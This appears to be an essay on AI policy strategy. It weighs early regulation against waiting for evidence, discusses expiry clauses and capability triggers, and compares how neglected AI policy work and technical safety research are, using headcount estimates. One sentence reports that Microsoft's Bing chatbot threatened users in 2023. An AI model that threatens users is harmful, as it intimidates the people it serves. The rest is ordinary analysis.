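The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 20 points in under four years. Companies abandoned promises that had seemed central to their identities. So the 2017 argument looks too strong as a claim about views, but more plausible as a claim about interests, because the groups now spending money on AI politics will still be there for the next policy dispute, even if public opinion changes.

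There are two reasons not to make too much of the reversals. News organisations report a politician who changes position and ignore the many who don't, so a list of reversals exaggerates how flexible people are. Early victories are also less valuable when positions are easy to reverse, as with Biden's order, which lasted fifteen months.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

An early answer can last and still be wrong. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s. His view dominated the field, and regulators relied on his findings, which set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A government that had waited for more researchers to study lead might have chosen a better limit, but people would have kept breathing lead in the meantime.

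In AI, this argument arose over SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Five days before the veto, Bommasani and colleagues published a statement arguing that any "highly committal" policy should rest on strong evidence of the risk, because a major law written without it might do more harm than good. In the meantime, they wanted research on marginal risk, more transparency from developers, monitoring for early signs of harm and perhaps a register of capable models.

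Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and some give no warning, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after nine successful flights.

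Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues complain that five of the statement's seventeen authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the statement's argument is wrong.

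Their main contribution is to separate substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning the release of certain models. A process rule governs how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an incident. Ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, they argue, but a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces the missing evidence.

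They list 15 such measures, including registration, outside risk assessments, reports on computing power and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the EU had enacted nine in full and five in part. The United States had only one nationally, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added several at state level, including whistleblower protections.

The two sides are close on process rules. Both want more transparency, and by July 2025 many of the scientists behind the 2024 statement were urging governments to require more disclosure from AI companies. They still disagree about how much proof a substantive rule needs. Proof is hardest to provide for sudden, unprecedented harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool, where regulators may have to step in before the damage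 has fully appeared.

Casper and colleagues are a little too relaxed about the burden of process rules. They argue that the paperwork is light and that the big developers have already promised to do much of it. That is convincing for registration but less so for outside assessments, which require scarce experts and access to company secrets. A process rule can also harden once auditors and compliance departments earn their living from a particular version of it.

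#### When waiting is better

The choice depends on how likely the early answer is to be wrong, how quickly somebody would correct it and whether it will still be possible to act later. In an invented example, a proposed rule has a 60% chance of preventing $15 million of harm a year and a 40% chance of costing $10 million a year. Five years of research would show which it would do.

| Choice | Expected net benefit over 20 years |
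|---|---|
| Adopt the rule permanently now | $100 million |
| Adopt it now and repeal it after two years if it is bad | $172 million |
| Wait five years, then adopt it if it is good | $135 million |
| Wait five years, with a 50% chance that opponents can then block it | $67.5 million |

Waiting is better than a permanent early rule if the chance of still being able to act later is above 74%. So if two people disagree only about whether interests will harden, the one who expects it should act now and the other should wait. An early rule that lawmakers can correct is better than both, provided they do correct it. If they repeal a bad rule only half the time, and otherwise leave it in place for the full 20 years, the benefit falls from $172 million to $136 million, about the same as waiting with no risk of being blocked.

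### Rules that are easier to undo

A review date requires someone to reconsider a rule. SB 53, for example, requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. This kind of review costs little and creates little uncertainty for companies, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

An expiry clause is stronger, because the rule ends unless lawmakers renew it. The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act also had expiry dates, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry clause therefore helps whichever side can more easily win the later vote. For an AI safety rule, that could well be the companies, which will still have lobbyists when public attention has moved on. Letting substantive limits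 expire but keeping the reporting duties would be safer, because lawmakers would then have evidence when they vote.

A third design ties a duty to a measured capability. Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a model's ability to do something dangerous, with responses chosen in advance. People who disagree about whether those conditions will arise can still agree on the rule. Suppose licensing would cost the industry $1 billion a year, but would apply only once models reached a dangerous capability. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance of that expects the rule to cost $50 million a year. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% still gets the protection if models reach that capability.

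The trigger needs a test that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic's old pledge to pause also depended on capabilities, and the company rewrote it. A legislature could avoid this by naming an outside body to run the test and requiring a public vote to change the threshold. The test will still become outdated, and it will miss any capability that nobody thought to measure.

### A test for whether a question is closing

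Each row of this table compares the present with about two years earlier.

| What to check | Still open | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the change | Roughly the same | Rising as owners build and users adapt |
| Organised money | Little, or substantial on both sides | Mostly on one side, which continues after a defeat |
| Gap between parties | Small, or changing direction | Wider in the same direction in three polls with the same wording |
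| Legal definitions | Each bill uses its own | New laws copy one that nobody has tested |
| Promises | The promiser can withdraw alone | A court, regulator or contract can enforce them |

The rows on cost and law deserve the most weight, since public opinion has been known to reverse within a few years, unlike built infrastructure. If either row suggests that the window for action is closing, somebody should start work now, even with an imperfect answer, and include a date for correcting it. If only the party gap is widening, it may be better to spend the time phrasing the policy so that neither side has to oppose it.

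## Comparing how neglected policy work and technical safety research are

An urgent question may not need another researcher if enough people already work on it. Several attempts to count the people working on AI policy and technical safety research now make it possible to check Brundage's 2017 claim that policy had become the more neglected of the two.

### The framework

Funders and career advisers often rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the three go by the names of scale, solvability and neglectedness, and the ranking depends on their product. They multiply neatly if each has a precise meaning:

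- **Importance** is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability** is the share of the problem that people solve by increasing the effort on it by 1%.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which one more person increases the effort.

In a field of 100 people, one more person adds 1% to the effort. If that solves 0.2% of the problem, and solving each 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives, the extra person saves 200 lives. In a field of 1,000 people, one more person adds only 0.1% to the effort and, at the same rate, saves 20 lives.

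The usual reason to expect an extra person to add less in a crowded field is that people take the best opportunities first. The first ten researchers on a problem can choose the ten most promising questions, so the thousandth has to choose from what is left or work on a question a colleague is already studying.

The simplest model of this assumes that the value of a field's work rises with the logarithm of the number of people in it: V = k ln N, where N is the number of people and k combines importance and tractability. Doubling a field then always adds the same value, whether it grows from 100 to 200 people or from 300 to 600. One more person adds about k/N, which halves when the field doubles.

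### McAleese's count

The most quoted figures now come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one. In 2022 he estimated about 300 FTEs in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work. By 2025 his estimates had risen to about 600 and 500, respectively.

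If policy work and technical research are equally important and tractable, one more policy person was worth 3 times as much as one more technical researcher in 2022 (300/100). By 2025 that had fallen to 1.2 times (600/500). Somebody who thought technical research was twice as important as policy work, and equally tractable, should therefore have chosen policy in 2022 and technical research in 2025.

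McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. He then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety. His technical list has 70 organisations, including a few that have closed. The non-technical list mixes think tanks, campaigners, forecasters, regulators and a grantmaker, so "policy" describes it only roughly.

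Readers objected that the figures for the companies were too low, and one said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had listed 30. The list also covers only organisations that he recognised as working on AI safety, which leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. Other entries are probably too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 FTEs, but one of its own researchers thought that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the most advanced AI.

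Another reader noticed that each new version of the data raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the current totals might be 50% to 100% too low. An undercount that large would seriously distort estimates of the field's size, but it would affect the comparison between policy and technical work only if it was worse for one of them.

The change since 2022 is more doubtful than the 2025 figures. McAleese's non-technical list adds up to 489 FTEs, and 294 of them work for organisations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only 100. The equivalent figure for technical research is 386, including three groups that have since closed. If every organisation had been as big in 2022 as it was in 2025 (or when it closed), an extra policy person in 2022 would have counted for 1.3 times as much as an extra technical one, almost the same as in 2025. Some of the apparent growth in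 policy work comes from better counting, but many of these organisations did grow, so the true figure for 2022 probably lies between 1.3 and 3.

Google Scholar profiles also provide evidence of growth. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and "AI governance" became much more fashionable in those years.

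### Earlier and later estimates

Only rough recollections are available for 2017. One of McAleese's readers, who was in the field in 2015, remembered at most 30 people doing research on extreme risks from AI. Early estimates put 20 to 50 full-time researchers in technical safety and only a handful of people in strategy or in policy for very advanced systems. If a handful means five to ten, an extra policy person counted for 2 to 10 times as much as an extra technical one. Brundage was therefore probably right that policy was the smaller field, though nobody could have said by how much.

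In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) gives the most careful account of the uncertainty. He estimated that about 400 people worked directly on the problem, three quarters of them on technical research, with a 90% chance that the total was between 200 and 1,000. He left out people still in training and people whose work might help only indirectly, and estimated that about 800 more worked in supporting roles.

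Hilton reached his total by combining three estimates. The first used a database of organisations and their staff, the second included a share of academic computer science, and the third adapted McAleese's 2022 figures. They gave averages of 196, 580 and 267 people respectively for technical work, and 151, 100 and 81 for governance and strategy. On these figures, an extra policy person counted for 1.3, 5.8 or 3.3 times as much as an extra technical one. Although Hilton was studying the same fields at the same time, the highest ratio is more than four times the lowest, mainly because academics are hard to classify.

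80,000 Hours has since raised its totals. Its guide to ranking problems estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which is roughly technical safety research. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) says McAleese's combined total of 1,100 may be too low and estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks. She doesn't divide them between policy and technical work, so her figure can't update the comparison. As of spring 2026, nobody seemed to have published a new count that separates the two.

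She also points out that the Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. Both AI fields are small by comparison, but the size of climate work matters little to someone choosing between the two AI fields.

### How the answer changes with the definition

Several defensible changes to McAleese's 2025 list give different results.

| Who counts | Technical | Policy | One more policy person counts for |
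|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the list | 604 | 489 | 1.2 technical people |
| Without the EU AI Office and the British and American AI institutes | 554 | 404 | 1.4 |
| With about 200 safety staff at OpenAI instead of 15 | 789 | 489 | 1.6 |
| Only people who do policy research | 604 | 201 | 3.0 |

The figure of 200 for OpenAI comes from press reports and probably includes people who handle abuse of its products as well as researchers. The last row counts the organisations that McAleese labels as research, plus the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which he lists under governance although it mostly does research. That row matters most to readers choosing a research question, because regulators and campaigners may need research on verification or benefit sharing but don't usually produce it.

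A broader definition of policy work reverses the result. If the 489 people on McAleese's list were a tenth of everyone who works on AI policy, roughly in line with Brundage's 2017 estimate, the whole field would have almost 4,900 people. One more person would then contribute about an eighth as much as one more technical researcher. But this comparison would be fair only if the technical side also included engineers who make today's products reliable, and nobody has counted them.

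Given all this, a ratio of 1.2 is too close to 1 to guide anyone's career, and personal differences matter more. On these figures, someone who would be 30% more productive as an engineer than as a policy analyst should become an engineer, even though policy is slightly less crowded. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem over a mediocre one on a top-tier problem.

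### Counting money instead of people

Donors and jobseekers may add the most in different fields, because engineers' salaries and computing power make technical research more expensive per person. Suppose a technical researcher costs $400,000 a year and a policy researcher $150,000. McAleese's technical list would then cost about $242 million a year and the policy list about $73 million, and one more dollar would count for 3.3 times as much in policy.

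This is consistent with the figure of 1.2 for people. A gift of $1.2 million would pay for three technical researchers, who would add 0.5% to their field, or eight policy researchers, who would add 1.6% to theirs. With these invented costs, a donor has a much stronger reason than a jobseeker to prefer policy.

Actual spending is harder to divide between technical and policy work. 80,000 Hours puts spending on alignment and control at $1 billion a year. That is about $1 million for each of the roughly 1,000 people in the field, far more than most of them can earn. The total must therefore include a lot of spending on computing power or on people left out of the headcount. There is no equally prominent figure for policy spending.

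In the spring of 2026, an estimated 30 to 60 grantmakers were distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. Probably more than half of that money came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so which field looks short of money depends heavily on one organisation's preferences. Grantmakers also said they left good proposals unfunded because they lacked the time to assess them, so one more capable grantmaker may add more than one more donor. American law limits how much lobbying charities can do, which makes research easier to fund than campaigns for particular laws.

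Britain began its work on frontier AI safety in 2023 with £100 million, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. McAleese classifies two thirds of the British institute's staff as technical. Counting government money therefore makes technical research look more crowded, although much of the institute's engineering work is testing models so that officials can make policy.

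**Company safety teams.** Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people who work on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight and make up about 3.4% of the companies' staff. Team sizes differ widely, with roughly 200 people at OpenAI and a reported two or three at xAI. The total is a columnist's estimate, not an audit, and companies don't share a definition of a safety job. Still, a few hundred people would be several times the 90 or so technical FTEs that McAleese assigns to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

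**Company policy and lobbying staff.** OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 on lobbying of all kinds. More than 3,400 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, though many spent only part of their time on it and represented firms that merely use AI. Adding them to the policy column would make policy look very crowded, even though most were paid to protect their clients' interests, which sometimes means opposing the policies that the people on McAleese's list want.

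### Whether races, benefits and openness are equally crowded

McAleese doesn't record what each policy organisation studies, so his list can't show how many people work on each of the three questions. 80,000 Hours estimates that only tens of people work directly on a related problem, preventing anyone from using AI to concentrate power.

Putting such numbers straight into the formula can mislead, because anyone can make their own subject look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. If 20 people worked on sharing AI's benefits between countries, one more would seem to count for 30 times as much as an extra technical researcher. By the same reasoning, a question that nobody has studied would be infinitely valuable, since k/N grows without limit as N approaches zero.

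Dividing policy research into separate questions doesn't make it more neglected, because each question has only a share of the field's importance as well as a share of its people. Suppose 500 policy researchers work on 25 equally important and tractable questions, with 20 people on each. An extra person adds 1/20 to the work on one question, which is 1/25 of the field. That adds 1/500 to the work of the whole field, the same as if it had not been divided. A question is more neglected than the rest only if its share of the people is smaller than its share of the importance. If sharing benefits between countries had 10% of the importance and 4% of the people, one more person would do 2.5 times as much good there as on an average policy question.

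Without a count, the best clues are who has an interest in each subject and who publishes on it.

| Question | Who already works on it | What seems scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Security researchers, game theorists and, since 2026, the AI companies themselves | People who can build and test methods of verification |
| Benefits within a country | Economists and finance ministries, mostly as part of general tax and welfare policy | Plans for an economy in which wages have shrunk sharply |
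| Benefits between countries | A few research groups | Detailed offers, and people from the countries that would receive them |
| Openness | Developers, chipmakers, regulators and safety researchers | Measurements by people with no stake in the result |

Of the three topics, openness probably has the most researchers, but many of them work for companies that gain from a particular answer. The sharing of benefits between countries seems to have the fewest. Researchers may have overlooked it, or they may doubt that any government would pay. If they doubt it, the small number of researchers reflects low tractability, and it would be a mistake to count neglectedness in the topic's favour without also lowering the estimate of its tractability.

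### Testing the method

#### Increasing returns

A new field may become more productive as it grows. The first person to study AI treaties has no colleagues to correct mistakes, no data and no contacts in government. Once the field has twenty people, some can specialise. Ord makes this kind of argument when he guesses that an early hour of field-building might produce a hundred later hours.

Some projects also need a minimum number of people to succeed. Suppose an inspection scheme needs 50 people to design the devices, test them and write the rules. The first 49 produce reports but no working scheme, and adding the fiftieth makes the scheme work. The logarithm instead assigns the most value to the first person and the least to the fiftieth.

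Defenders of the logarithm can reply that nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the work could need anywhere from 100 to 10,000 people, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in each doubling within that range. The chance that N people are enough is then ln(N/100)/ln(100), and one more person raises it by about 1/(4.6N). That is 0.043 percentage points at 500 people and 0.036 at 600, a ratio of 1.2 as before. The logarithm is therefore a reasonable model for a problem of unknown size, but a poor one for a particular project whose needs somebody can list.

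Asking how many people each field needs helps to decide between the two. One of Hilton's readers complained that his article didn't say whether 400 people should become 500 or 500,000. McAleese later suggested a few thousand, because about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project and about as many work on site at CERN, the European physics laboratory. He got these figures from a chatbot. His examples don't narrow the estimate much, because they also include the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, and Newton, who found the law of gravitation alone.

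The formula also counts only people working now and ignores past work. If technical research had always grown at 21% a year and non-technical work at about 30%, the rates McAleese reports, they would have accumulated about 3,200 and 1,900 person-years respectively by 2025. By this measure, an extra year of policy work counts for 1.7 times as much as an extra year of technical work. But past work matters only if it is still relevant, and a policy paper about the AI of 2019 may have become outdated faster than a mathematical result.

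#### Work that needs both kinds of people

The comparison assumes that each field produces value separately. This can be wrong. Verification, for example, needs both technical work to build the monitoring devices and policy work to persuade governments to accept them.

Suppose each verification project needs two engineers for every policy expert. With 40 engineers and 30 policy experts, ten of the policy experts have no engineers to work with. Another policy expert would add nothing, while two more engineers would let one of the ten start work. Yet under the formula, adding policy experts looks more useful, because there are fewer of them than engineers.

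The formula still holds when the fields depend on each other more weakly. If their joint output is their sizes multiplied together, a 1% increase in either field raises the output by 1%, so an extra person still adds more in the smaller field. The formula fails only when one kind of person can't substitute for the other at all. In practice, some substitution is usually possible, because an engineer can learn some policy and a lawyer can learn how a data centre works. Organisations have said that they particularly need people who understand both, but a headcount that assigns each person to a single field can't show that shortage.

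#### Many applicants, few senior people

A field can be small because few people want to join it or because it has room for few of those who do. In 2026 AI safety had plenty of applicants, but many fellowships, the short programmes through which most researchers enter the field, accepted fewer than 3% of those who applied. Even so, between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows were expected to finish that year, about twice as many people as McAleese had counted in both fields together.

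Employers mainly lacked experienced people who could work independently and supervise the new arrivals. Policy had a similar shortage. Perhaps several hundred people finished its 15 to 20 fellowships each year, but too few people knew from experience how governments make decisions. Many policy jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or residence in Washington or Brussels.

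How much an extra person adds depends on who would otherwise fill the post. If the best applicant for a junior post would do work worth 100 and the runner-up would do work worth 95, hiring the best one adds only 5. If a senior post would otherwise stay empty for a year, filling it adds the whole year's work, plus any extra work the juniors do because they are properly supervised. A former diplomat might therefore be very valuable to a field in which another graduate would add little.

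The reply is that the field can only get experienced staff by training junior ones. This is convincing if it has ten years to train them. If the shortest forecasts for advanced AI are right, it doesn't, and recruiting people from government, the chip industry or arms control would help sooner.

#### Opposing effort

The formula assumes that everyone in a field is working toward the same goal, which is reasonable for a mathematical problem but not for a political contest. If a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the people lobbying on it, the value of adding one supporter to an existing 100 depends on the number of opponents.

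| Opponents | Chance the bill passes | What one more supporter adds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.08 percentage points |
| 100 | 50% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 900 | 10% | 0.09 percentage points |

An extra supporter adds most to a bill's chance of passing when the sides are evenly matched, and about a third as much when either side is far ahead. But if a company opposed to the bill hires another lobbyist each time the bill's supporters do, the chance stays at 50% and both sides have wasted their money. AI companies and their investors could probably afford to do this for a long time, given the sums they have already pledged to super PACs.

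People who favour policy work can answer that much of it, such as designing a chip monitor or a form for reporting incidents, attracts little opposition and may later make a bill easier to defend. They can also point out that technical research faces opposition too, since companies keep building more capable systems that need new safety methods. One of McAleese's readers estimated that research on capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. If capabilities research grew by 35% a year, the ratio of safety research to capabilities research would halve about every six years, even though the number of safety researchers would more than triple in that time.
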